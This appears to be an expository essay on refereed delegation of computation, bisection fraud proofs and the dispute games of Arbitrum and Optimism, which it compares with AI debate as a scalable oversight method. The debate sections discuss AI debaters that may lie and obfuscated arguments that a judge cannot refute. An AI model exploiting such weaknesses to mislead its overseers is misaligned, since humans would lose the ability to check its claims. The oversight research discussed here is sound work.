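# Refereed delegation of computation and bisection fraud proofs as working counterparts of AI debate

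## The problem of checking work that is too long to repeat

Refereed delegation of computation lets a weak computer get a correct answer from several powerful computers that it does not trust. The weak computer, or client, gives the same job to two or more servers. If their answers match, it accepts the answer. If they differ, the client acts as a referee. It makes the servers narrow their disagreement, by repeated halving, to one small step, then carries out that step itself to see which server was right. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, set out the method under that name and proved that the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. Some blockchain systems settle disputes in much the same way, with a smart contract (a program that the blockchain itself runs) as the referee. In AI safety, researchers have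 proposed debate, in which a human referees an argument between two AI systems that both know more than the human does.

In all these cases, the referee lacks the resources to redo the work. Suppose the owner of a phone wants to know which bitcoins are still unspent. The answer depends on the whole history of Bitcoin transactions. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich described a system for this in *VerSum* (2014). The history then ran to 14 gigabytes, and a server that processed it built up about 365 gigabytes of supporting data. A phone can't do this, so it asks two servers. If their answers differ, the phone has no reason yet to prefer either one. One of the servers may have a bad disk, a wrong setting or a dishonest owner. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (2013), point out that customers of a computing service can seldom detect such faults because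 they can't see inside it.

### States, steps and traces

To narrow a dispute, the parties have to be able to divide the work into steps, and a computation is already divided into steps. A machine's *state* at any moment is everything it needs to continue: the contents of its memory, its registers (the few values the processor is handling) and its position in the program. The *step function* f is the fixed rule that turns one state into the next. From a starting state s₀, the machine goes to s₁ = f(s₀), then to s₂ = f(s₁), and so on until it stops. The full sequence of states is the *trace*. If the same state always leads to the same next state, the computation is deterministic.

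A small example is a machine that adds the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its state is a pair, (total, counter). Each step adds the counter to the total, then lowers the counter by one, and the machine stops when the counter reaches zero. Because every step follows the same rule, the state doesn't need to include a position in a program. One party runs the machine correctly and reports 10, while another reports 11 and offers a matching trace.

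| After step | Correct trace | Trace ending in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 1 | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |
| 3 | (9, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 4 | (10, 0) | (11, 0) |

The second party broke the rule only at step 3, where 7 + 2 became 10. Its last step, 10 + 1 = 11, is correct. One bad step is enough to make the output wrong even if every other step follows the rule, so spot checks are nearly useless against a careful liar. A referee that samples a thousand steps at random from a trace of a billion has about one chance in a million of finding the bad one. Reading the whole trace would find it, but, as Walfish and Blumberg observe, that takes as much work as running the program.

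However, a false output requires at least one wrong step. The job fixes the starting state, and if every step obeyed f, the trace would end at 10. So any trace from (0, 4) to (11, 0) contains at least one wrong step, which a referee could recognise with a single addition if someone pointed to it.

The designer can choose any size of step that the referee can execute. Canetti and his co-authors built a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs, where the steps are those of the processor. Van den Hooff and colleagues used coarser steps, recording only when one function calls another or returns a value. Their example is a function F(x) = G(x) + H(x), with G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. The record for F(5) has eight entries: call F(5), call G(5), call H(10), return 11, return 22, call H(5), return 6, return 28. The record omits the arithmetic inside each function because the client can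 do that much itself.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

The toy machine's state is two numbers, but a real machine's state may fill gigabytes. A referee too weak to run the program is usually too weak to receive even one such state, so the parties exchange fingerprints of states instead.

A cryptographic hash function turns a bit string of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such a function *collision-resistant* if finding any two distinct inputs with the same output is computationally infeasible. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* puts the collision resistance of the common function SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, at about 128 bits, so an attacker should expect to need on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts. This strength is an assumption that nobody has proved. Cryptographic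 systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", as Anthropic (2026) wrote when it and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which builds signatures from hash functions.

A party that sends the hash of a state has made a *commitment*. It cannot swap in a different state later, because the new one would have a different hash. But to check even a single byte of the state against a plain hash, the referee would need the entire state.

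A Merkle tree removes that difficulty. If the memory is divided into eight blocks, B1 to B8, the party hashes each block to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It hashes those four results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes these two together to get a single value, the root, which is the commitment.

The referee asks what block 3 contains. The party sends B3 and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The referee hashes B3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with that to get h1234, and combines the result with h5678. If the final hash matches the root it already holds, the referee accepts B3. To pass off a false block, the party would need a different path of values leading to the same root, which would require a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, somewhere along that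 path.

A Merkle proof for one block in a memory of eight contains three hashes. Each doubling of the memory adds one more, so a memory of N blocks needs log₂ N hashes. For a memory of 2³⁰ blocks of 32 bytes each, about 34 gigabytes, the proof contains 30 hashes and takes up less than a kilobyte.

The referee can use the same hashes when a step writes to memory. If the step changes B3, the referee replaces the old block with the new one, repeats the calculation with the same three neighbours and gets the root of the changed memory. A step of a real processor touches only a few places in memory, so the referee can open those places, execute the step and work out the commitment to the next state without seeing the rest. The data that lets it do this is called a *one-step proof*.

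A commitment doesn't show that the committed state is correct, because a dishonest server can run a different program and commit to its memory. A Merkle tree also doesn't save any computing by itself. Van den Hooff and colleagues note that a client who looks something up in such a tree has to repeat the lookup on the opened data, which is why their system uses the trees only for small steps of the larger job.

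### Completeness, soundness and one honest party

Researchers judge such a protocol by two properties. It is *complete* if a true claim wins whenever an honest party defends it, whatever the opponent does. It is *sound* if a false claim loses whenever an honest party attacks it, whatever its defender does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines these properties using probabilities. The referee must accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. For a deterministic computation, c can be 1 and s can be 0, so the honest party always wins. Where chance plays a part, the referee can run the protocol several times and take the majority verdict, which widens the gap between c and s. The definition also limits the honest party's computing time but not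 the dishonest party's. Without that limit, the guarantee could depend on the honest party having more computing power than it really has.

Both properties assume that at least one party is honest. The referee does not need to know which one, and the dishonest parties may all be working together. Majority voting requires a much stronger assumption. An attacker who controls three of five servers wins a vote, but must control all five to defeat refereed delegation. Even if the five servers return five different answers, the client still finds the right one.

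The assumption can still fail. Walfish and Blumberg object to plain replication because it depends on failures being independent, while cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software everywhere. Refereed delegation is also vulnerable to shared faults, because if every server has the same bug, they all return the same wrong answer, no dispute begins, and the client accepts it. A client is safer choosing servers that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

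Some methods don't require any party to be honest. In the approach that Walfish and Blumberg survey, a single untrusted server returns its output together with a proof that the output is right. The server first translates the program into a circuit of simple logical operations and records the value on every wire. It then encodes that record in a longer string, built so that an error anywhere in the record shows up almost everywhere in the encoding. A few random probes are then enough to catch an error that they would probably miss in the raw record. A theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs brings the number down to three bits. For decades the approach was impractical because, by the survey's account, generating and checking a proof would have taken thousands of years. By 2013 researchers had sped up the naive versions by a factor of around a trillion. The server still has to do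 extra work to produce its proof, whereas the elaborate part of refereed delegation begins only when somebody disagrees.

The more important difference here is the kind of work each method can handle. Single-server proofs need the whole task in mathematical form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind these proofs become false once the computation may consult a black box, meaning something that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can write down. For an AI developer, human judgement is such a box. The same paper shows that efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

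### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a difficulty in training AI systems on human feedback. A person can show the system how to do some tasks, and can recognise a good result in others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. But for some tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle.

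They proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human never sees the many other considerations about beaches and weather. Each debater picks the statement most damaging to the other, and the hope is that when both debaters are strong, the statements they choose are good evidence about the ones they left out.

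The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and proves only an analogous result in complexity theory. A judge limited to a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing can settle the problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which contains whatever a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In one of the paper's examples, which is very close to refereed delegation, two debaters who disagree about how many primes lie below some huge number keep halving the range until the judge has to test only one number.

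"AI safety via debate" also reports one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four from 48.2% to 85.2%. This is encouraging, but pixels are unusually reliable evidence because the debaters could choose which ones to show but could not alter them, much as a party can open a block of a Merkle tree but cannot forge one. The paper itself states that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal cannot be a lie.

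Disputes in ordinary language sometimes also narrow to a single point that is easy to check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine one AI system submitting a large change to software and another reviewing it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns a wrong value. The author traces through the function, the reviewer points to one call to an outside library, the author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the software uses a different version from the documented one. A human can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

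The reviewer in this story knew where the error was. Likewise, anyone who doubts the answer 11 can run the toy machine and see that the traces diverge at step 3. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that human debaters often could not find the error in an argument. They ran into what is now called an obfuscated argument, whose conclusion both sides know to be false although neither can tell which step is wrong. Such an argument has a bad step, just as the false trace does, and the judge might well recognise that step if shown it. We therefore need to explain why narrowing a dispute works for computations and whether it also works for arguments in words.

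## Refereed delegation: two servers and a weak client

If two servers run the same program from the same starting state and report different results, their traces must diverge somewhere, and the client only has to find one place where they do. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) used this observation to build a protocol for any function that can be computed in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. They stated it for Turing machines, the textbook model in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time, and then adapted it to ordinary processors. The client has to assume that at least one server is honest and that no server can find collisions in the hash function the protocol uses.

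### The protocol

The client has a program, an input and the number of steps T that the program will run. It reads the input and computes the commitment to the starting state itself.

1. The client sends the program and the input to servers A and B, and both run it.
2. Each server reports its result and a commitment to its final state. If the reports match, the client accepts the result and stops.
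3. If they differ, the client marks a left end at step 0 and a right end at step T. It asks both servers for their commitments to the state halfway between the two ends.
4. If those commitments match, the halfway point becomes the new left end. If they differ, it becomes the new right end. The client goes on halving until the two ends are neighbouring steps.
5. The servers open the parts of the left-hand state that the next step reads or writes. The client checks these parts against the commitment, executes the step and works out the commitment to the state that should follow. It rejects any server that committed to something else.

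Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) found the same procedure independently and credit Canetti and his co-authors with the idea. A server might also refuse to answer, so their paper, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, sets a deadline for every move. A party that misses one loses immediately.

### A dispute over eight steps

Suppose the job is to start from 3 and apply the rule "square the number and add 1" eight times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The state is a single small number, so the servers can send it directly instead of hashing it. Server A is honest. Server B writes 6 instead of 5 at step 6 and follows the rule everywhere else.

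| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 3 | 10 | 4 | 17 | 96 | 2 | 5 | 26 | 95 |
| Server B | 3 | 10 | 4 | 17 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 37 | 12 |

A reports 95 and B reports 12. The client asks both servers for the state at step 4. Both answer 96, so the client next searches between steps 4 and 8. At step 6, A answers 5 and B answers 6, so the client searches between steps 4 and 6. At step 5, both answer 2, so the client computes the move from step 5 to step 6 itself. It gets 2² + 1 = 5, rejects B and accepts 95.

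The client has executed one of the eight steps. It did not check any of A's other steps, and it accepts A's answer of 95 only because it caught B in an error and assumes that one of the two servers is honest.

### Why the honest server always wins

The proof relies on the servers agreeing at the left end and disagreeing at the right end in every round. This invariant holds at the start because the client fixed the starting state and the servers reported different results. Each round preserves it, because the halfway point becomes the left end if the servers agree there and the right end if they disagree. The gap shrinks each round until the two ends are adjacent steps, L and L + 1.

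Now suppose A is honest. Then A committed to the true state at step L, and B gave the same commitment. Unless B has found a collision, it can't open that commitment to anything but the true state. The client therefore executes the step on true data and gets the true next state. This matches A's next commitment but not B's, so the client rejects B.

This argument holds however B chooses its answers, even if B has no trace and makes up each answer on the spot. Suppose B expects the client to catch it at step 6 and answers 5 there, in agreement with A. It must then explain how two steps lead from 5 to 12. If it answers 26 at step 7, the client computes the last step and gets 95 instead of 12. If it answers anything else at step 7, the client computes 5² + 1 = 26 and catches it there. A dispute over eight steps has three rounds, and in each one B either agrees with A or doesn't. The dispute can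 therefore go eight ways, each ending at a different step, so B can choose only the step at which it fails.

The guarantee covers the result, but not every step that led to it. Bisection doesn't always find the first wrong step. If B's trace left the true one at step 2, returned to it at step 4 and left it again at step 6, the client would never learn of the first divergence. Some errors also have no effect on the result. A server that writes 80 instead of 17 at step 3 still reaches 96 at step 4, because 80 is −17 modulo 97 and has the same square. Both servers would then report 95, and there would be nothing to dispute.

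The honest server can easily answer each question by looking up its own trace or rerunning part of the program. It doesn't need to see B's trace, understand how B cheated or guess where the error is, because the client finds the error by comparing the two servers' answers. The human debaters whom Barnes and Christiano observed had no such record and had to work out for themselves where the other side's argument was flawed.

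When a program stops by itself, the servers may disagree about how many steps it took. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, deal with this by checking for a halted state. If A claims that the program stopped at step 900 and B claims step 1,000, the client asks both for the state at step 900. A has to show a halted machine and B a running one, so they disagree at that step and the client can bisect the first 900 steps.

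The protocol's security also depends on the hash function. If B knew a false state with the same Merkle root as the true one, it could open the false state in the last round, and the step from there would lead to B's false claim. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that with fixed-length hashes, collisions become likely even by accident once a task is large enough. With 256-bit hashes, no real computation comes close to that size. A client could still guard against collisions by requiring complete states instead of roots, but this would mean sending and processing much more data.

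### What a dispute costs

Each round halves the disputed part of the computation, so a dispute over T steps takes about log₂ T rounds. A thousand steps take 10 rounds, a million take 20 and a trillion take 40. According to Kong and colleagues, the client in the protocol by Canetti and his co-authors does work of order log T + log S, where S is the memory size. The first term comes from the rounds and the second from the Merkle proofs in the last step.

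A whole dispute over a trillion steps fits into a few kilobytes. The client receives one 32-byte hash from each server in each of the 40 rounds, or 2,560 bytes in total. The last step adds a few Merkle proofs of less than a kilobyte each, even for the 34-gigabyte memory of the earlier example. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's description for a Turing machine, the party defending its result opens the position of the head, the symbol under it, the symbols on either side and the machine's internal state, both before and after the step.

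The number of rounds is adjustable. In the version by Teutsch and Reitwießner, one party sends c commitments spaced evenly across the disputed stretch, and the other names the first one it rejects. This cuts the number of rounds to log T / log c. With c = 1,024, a dispute over a trillion steps takes 4 rounds instead of 40, but each round carries about 33 kilobytes of hashes. Fewer rounds are worth the larger messages wherever each exchange is slow, as on a blockchain.

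The servers do most of the computation. At least two of them run the program, so the total computation is at least double that of running it once, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde*. They estimate that a cryptographic proof from a single server takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself, even with the best current techniques.

A dispute adds to the servers' work because no server can store a trillion complete states. A server can instead recompute states when asked. To answer the first question, it reruns the first half of the program. For the second question it runs a quarter, for the third an eighth, and so on. If it keeps copies of the state at the current left end and at the latest halfway point, answering all the questions takes less work than one further run, apart from hashing one complete state per round. A server can avoid the rerun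 by updating its Merkle root after every step of the first run, but then it does extra work even if nobody disputes the result. Kong and colleagues put this extra work at a factor of log S, since every write to memory changes a whole path of hashes.

Canetti and colleagues also tested the protocol in practice by building Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. A Turing machine needs many more steps than a processor to do the same job, so Quin replaces the Turing machine's head and tape with the registers and memory of an x86 processor, the kind in most personal computers. The team ran Quin on live cloud servers with several settings and judged the protocol practical and efficient for both the servers and the client.

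The servers must be able to reproduce each other's work exactly. If a program reads the clock or draws random numbers, two honest servers will produce different traces, and the client will wrongly reject one of them. The client can prevent this by including a fixed time and fixed random numbers in the input. Different hardware can also round the same arithmetic differently, a problem that is worst in disputes over neural networks.

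### Disputes without a trace

Some tasks don't need bisection, because a challenger can point directly to an error in the result. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the multiplication of two matrices as an example. Each entry of the result is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding the products. Suppose the row is (2, 1, 3) and the column is (4, 5, 2). The correct entry is 8 + 5 + 6 = 19, but the server that did the work reports 20. A challenger identifies this entry and sends its running totals, which are 0, 8, 13 and 19. To defend its answer, the server must point to a wrong addition among the three, and there isn't one. If the server had been right, the challenger could have reached a different total only through a wrong addition, which the server could have pointed to.

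Sums can be halved in a way that does not depend on the order of steps. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a client that wants the sum of a function t over all 2ᵈ inputs of d bits. One server states the total and the totals of the two halves. If the overall total is false, at least one half total must be false too, because two true half totals would add up to the true total. The other server names a false half, and the first server must split that half in the same way. After d rounds one input is left, and the client evaluates t there itself.

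With d = 3 there are eight values, say 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, which add up to 31. A dishonest server claims 32 and splits it into 9 and 23. The honest server names the second half as wrong, since its true total is 22. The dishonest server splits 23 into 14 and 9, and the honest server names the 9, which should be 8. The dishonest server splits 9 into 2 and 7, and the honest server names the 7. The client evaluates the function for the eighth value and gets 6. The servers then swap roles, so the client evaluates the function twice in all.

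In this game the honest server has to pick the false half itself, so it must know the true total of each half. For d = 40, that means adding up about a trillion values.

*Refereed Learning* uses such sums to help a client choose the more accurate of two machine-learning models when the truth is expensive to establish. For example, the models might predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. A client working alone needs on the order of 10,000 such checks to estimate the models' error rates to within one percentage point, but with two servers it needs at most one. The servers report the true values for all the sampled cases, and if they disagree, the client runs the experiment for one disputed case. A server that reported the wrong value is dishonest, so the client takes all the other values from its rival. The client can accept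 thousands of values after a single experiment because it assumes that one server is honest.

This saving means more work for the servers. If the client wants a model whose error rate is within a small factor of the better one's, however small both rates are, the servers may have to evaluate the models on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with d. The paper proves that no general protocol can avoid this. It also explains that existing protocols for refereed delegation don't cover this case because they require a fully specified, deterministic computation and an input that the client can read in full, whereas these models are black boxes. For computations that meet those requirements, one of the 2013 protocols is now in commercial use.

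### Competing provers and the one-round protocol

The idea of a weak referee with two opposed experts is older than cloud computing. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace it to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, who introduced refereed games. In these games, an efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers that have unlimited computing power. One prover tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true, and the other that it is false.

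In *Making Games Short* (1997), Feige and Kilian determined which problems such a verifier can settle. With a single round of messages, it can settle exactly those in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can settle exactly those in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Debate, where both sides hear everything, reaches only PSPACE however many rounds it has, so the difference comes from the private messages.

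Bisection helps explain the EXP result, because a computation of 2ⁿ steps needs only n halvings. But a prover with unlimited power can find hash collisions, so a hash doesn't bind it to a single version of the computation. Feige and Kilian turned the computation into polynomials instead. Their model also allows the honest prover to do an enormous amount of work, which Kong and colleagues single out as a practical drawback. Refereed delegation reduced that work to roughly the amount needed to run the program.

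*Refereed delegation of computation* contains a second protocol that builds more directly on the work of Feige and Kilian. It takes a single round and uses polynomials instead of hashes and bisection. It applies to logic circuits with few layers, which correspond to tasks that many processors can finish quickly by sharing the work.

Polynomials spread an error across many points. Suppose one layer of a circuit produces four values. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3, in arithmetic modulo 97, takes those values at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it also has a value at each of the other 93 points. A server that falsifies one of the four values ends up with a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three points, and these two already agree at the three points where the server gave correct values, so they differ at the other 94. A client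 that checks the polynomial at a random point therefore catches the error about 97% of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it checks one of the four original values at random. Real protocols use larger fields and polynomials in several variables.

The client still needs to know the true value at its random point. It can get this value by working down through the circuit to the input, because each layer's polynomial depends in a known way on the polynomial for the layer below. The client evaluates the input's polynomial itself, in little more time than it takes to read the input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum worked out such a method for a single server in 2008, but the number of rounds grew with the number of layers. With two competing servers, the client can send all its questions at once.

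Kol and Raz independently found a similar one-round protocol and generalised it. For a circuit of depth d and size s, their r-round protocol needs about d^(1/r) bits of communication, times a factor polynomial in log s. As in bisection, more rounds mean less communication. Ignoring the log s factor, a circuit a million layers deep needs about 1,000,000 bits with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

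The one-round protocol holds even against a dishonest server with unlimited computing power, apart from a small probability of error. At the time, every known one-round protocol for a single server relied on a limit on the server's computing power. But the protocol is limited by circuit depth. A circuit that follows a program one step at a time has at least as many layers as the program has steps, and for many programs nobody knows a much shallower circuit. For those programs, a single round of messages would be about as long as the computation, while bisection handles them easily.

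Another difference is that bisection can take place entirely in public, while in Kol and Raz's model the client talks to each server over a private channel and the servers don't talk to each other. The proof above doesn't limit what B knows, so B loses even if it sees every message between A and the client.

### Several servers, and no honest one

With more than two servers, the client can group them by the answers they report and settle disputes between two answers at a time. Arun and colleagues state that if there are k different answers, the client rejects k − 1 of them, and if any server is honest, its answer remains. Five servers with five different answers need four disputes. For a job of a trillion steps, this takes 160 rounds if the client holds the disputes one after another, or at most 120 if it runs a knockout tournament with simultaneous disputes.

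Sorting servers by answer is risky. Suppose C and D both report the right answer, but C is dishonest and the client lets C speak for both. C can then lose the bisection on purpose by giving wrong replies, and the client would reject D's correct answer too. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) prevents this by having each party commit to its entire trace beforehand. A server builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of all its states, one leaf per step, and sends the root with its answer. Servers that send the same root are bound to the same trace, so any of them can reply for the group, and the client can check each reply against the root. But for a long computation, a tree with one leaf per step can become too big to store.

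Once the client has two such roots, it can find the disagreement by walking down both trees together. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) describes such a walk for comparing two servers' records of a blockchain. In the modulo-97 dispute, the trees would have eight leaves, for the states at steps 1 to 8. The roots differ, so the client asks each server for the two hashes just below. The hashes for steps 1 to 4 match, so the first difference must be in steps 5 to 8. One level down, the hashes covering steps 5 and 6 differ. At the leaves, the servers agree about step 5 but disagree about step 6. If two hashes match, everything beneath them matches too, so this walk always finds the first difference between the traces, which ordinary bisection can miss.

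All of these methods fail if no server is honest. Two dishonest servers can return the same wrong answer, which triggers no dispute, or they can stage a dispute. Suppose A and B agree to claim the false state 6 at step 6. A computes correctly from there, gets 37 at step 7 and reports 12. B claims 40 at step 7 and reports 49. The client bisects and finds that the servers agree at steps 4 and 6 but differ at step 7. It computes 6² + 1 = 37, rejects B and accepts 12, although the correct result is 95.

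The client executed its one step correctly, but it wrongly treated the servers' agreement about step 6 as a sign that the state was true. That inference is safe only when at least one of the servers is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider the assumption of an honest server too strong for an open network of strangers, and rely on payments and penalties instead. A single honest newcomer would expose both A and B by answering 5 at step 6, and on a public blockchain anyone who can run the program may take that role.

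## How one dispute is settled on an optimistic rollup

An optimistic rollup executes transactions away from a blockchain and posts the results to it. The results stand unless somebody disputes them in time. In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) named Arbitrum, Base and Optimism as the three leading optimistic rollups, with over $30 billion between them in February 2025. All three post their results to Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts.

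Users send transactions to the rollup's sequencer, a server that puts them in order and posts them to Ethereum in compressed batches. Other computers, called validators, execute the transactions. About once an hour on Arbitrum, a validator posts an *assertion*, a commitment to the resulting state of the rollup, including every account balance. A contract on Ethereum holds the money that users have moved to the rollup and pays out withdrawals according to the latest accepted state. Anyone who got a false state accepted could give themselves a huge balance and withdraw it. Berger and colleagues estimate that about $10 billion could be stolen from Arbitrum this way.

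The referee in a dispute is also a contract on Ethereum, and it has very little computing power. Every Ethereum node repeats the work of every contract, so Ethereum limits the work in each block. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, estimated that all of Ethereum could compute about 1,600 hashes a second, while their prototype computed 970,000 on a five-year-old laptop. A contract therefore can't re-execute an hour of a rollup's transactions, but it can execute a single machine instruction, which is all that refereed delegation requires of it. Rollup developers use the term *fraud proof* for the procedure by which a challenger shows the contract that an assertion is wrong.

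### Arbitrum's original protocol

In the protocol that Kalodner and colleagues designed, the proposer posts a deposit and an assertion covering N steps of a virtual machine (a processor simulated in software). If nobody objects before a deadline, the contract accepts the assertion and returns the deposit. A challenger who objects must also post a deposit. The proposer then splits the assertion in half by committing to the machine's state at the midpoint, and the challenger picks the half it disputes. They repeat this until the dispute is over a single step. A party that misses a deadline loses. The winner gets back its own deposit and half of the loser's, and the other half of the loser's deposit goes to the blockchain's operators for refereeing.

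Canetti and his co-authors had the client compare two commitments in every round. Here only the proposer supplies commitments, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute, so no comparison is needed. In the dispute over "square the number and add 1", B is the proposer and claims 12 instead of 95. B correctly gives 96 as the state at step 4, so A disputes the second half. After two more rounds, B has to prove that the rule leads from 2 to 6, which it can't. During the three rounds, the contract checks only that the moves arrive on time and that each pair of halves fits together.

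The proposer must defend the one remaining disputed step with a one-step proof. Suppose the instruction takes 5 and 3 from the top of the machine's stack and adds them. The proposer reveals the instruction, the two numbers and the hashes that stand for the rest of the state. The contract checks these against the root that both parties accept, adds 5 and 3, and computes the root of the new state. If that root differs from the one in the proposer's assertion, the challenger wins.

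Kalodner and colleagues designed the virtual machine so that this proof never exceeds a small fixed size. A Merkle proof grows with the size of the memory, so they gave the machine no large memory. Instead, it has only tuples, which are lists of up to eight values, any of which can be another tuple. A program that needs a large memory builds a tree of tuples and walks down it one instruction at a time. Reading an item this way takes more instructions, but the contract can check each instruction with little computation.

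A dishonest challenger may be working with the proposer and lose on purpose, so the 2018 protocol discards every challenged assertion, even if its proposer wins. The proposer can post it again, and an honest validator can then challenge it. Someone who challenges every assertion can stall the system, but loses at least half a deposit each time. Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* that the winner of a game on current rollups may also be wrong, because the other player can lose on purpose.

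### A dispute on Arbitrum One

Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup, switched to a newer protocol called BoLD in February 2025. Until then, only approved validators could challenge an assertion, as The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* reported. Now anyone with enough money can challenge one. L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, lists the settings in force in October 2026 on its page *Arbitrum One*.

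Suppose a validator posts a false assertion, along with the required stake of 3,600 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency). The contract will accept the assertion after 6 days and 8 hours unless somebody posts a rival assertion that starts from the same state. An honest validator posts one, also stakes 3,600 ETH and opens a challenge.

The two parties first look for the block on which they differ. A block is a group of transactions that the rollup processes together. Each party commits to the full list of states, one per block, in a Merkle tree, and they bisect that list. A single tree over every machine instruction would be too big, so they then build new trees for the disputed block alone, starting with one whose leaves mark off large chunks of instructions. Once they have found the disputed chunk, they build another tree with a leaf for each instruction in it. A party stakes a further 555 ETH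 to search over chunks and 79 ETH to search over single instructions. The halving moves require no extra stake, because the contract can check each one against the root of the tree.

The search ends at a single instruction of WebAssembly (WASM), a compact instruction set that can run on many kinds of computer. A contract on Ethereum executes that instruction to determine the winner, and the party that made the false assertion can lose its stake.

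Berger and colleagues estimate that the honest party must send at most about 60 transactions, each using roughly half a million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. A complete defence therefore takes up to about 30 million gas, which was the limit for a single Ethereum block when they wrote.

The contract also adds up how long each party's claims have stood without a rival, and it confirms a claim once the total reaches 6 days and 8 hours. A party that stops answering therefore loses. If both sides move as slowly as they can, the dispute lasts 12 days and 17 hours.

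### Optimism's dispute game

OP Mainnet, Optimism's main rollup, also uses bisection, but there both sides post claims about intermediate states. In Optimism's *The Game's Afoot*, each claim has a position in a binary tree and counts as true unless somebody counters it. A player who thinks the latest claim is false attacks it by committing to an earlier state, while one who thinks it is true defends it by committing to a later state, since the disagreement must then come later.

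The tree is 73 levels deep. According to Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, claims in the upper levels concern the state of the whole rollup at some point in its history, and claims in the lower levels concern the state of a virtual processor as it processes one block. The split is at level 30, which leaves 43 levels for the processor's trace, enough for trillions of instructions. At the bottom, a contract executes one instruction of MIPS, an old and simple processor design.

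A proposer on OP Mainnet needs far less money to begin than one on Arbitrum, but each move deeper in the tree requires a larger bond. Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives a bond of 0.08 ETH for a move at the top of the tree, rising by about 9.5% per level to 60 ETH at the bottom. The bonds along a full path total about 691 ETH. Whoever successfully counters a claim collects its bond. Each side has 3.5 days on a chess-style clock and always gets at least three hours to answer a move.

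An Arbitrum validator commits to the whole list of states before the halving starts, so it can't change them later. Optimism's game has no such commitment, and L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet* points out that a player can open with a correct claim and then post a wrong midpoint. Honest players therefore have to watch the moves on their own side as well as their opponents'. An audit by the security firm Spearbit (2024) found that an honest defender with limited funds could lose all its ETH by following the wrong strategy. An honest party is guaranteed to win only if it plays every move correctly and can pay for those moves.

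### Why the window is about a week

The window is a week long to guard against censorship, since validators can execute transactions as they arrive and notice an error sooner. An attacker who controlled enough of Ethereum could keep an honest party's transactions out of every block until that party's time ran out. Berger and colleagues report that Ethereum's users widely believe such censorship couldn't last more than seven days before the community switched to a new version of the chain. The major rollups chose their windows accordingly.

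An attacker without that much control could still bribe the computers that assemble Ethereum's blocks. Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding contest. The window contains T blocks, and the defender, with a budget of D, has to get N moves into them. In each block the defender offers a fee, and the attacker can keep the move out by matching it. The defender's best plan is to offer D/N every time. To stop it, the attacker has to win T − N + 1 blocks, so it succeeds only if its budget A satisfies

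A ≥ (T − N + 1) × D/N.

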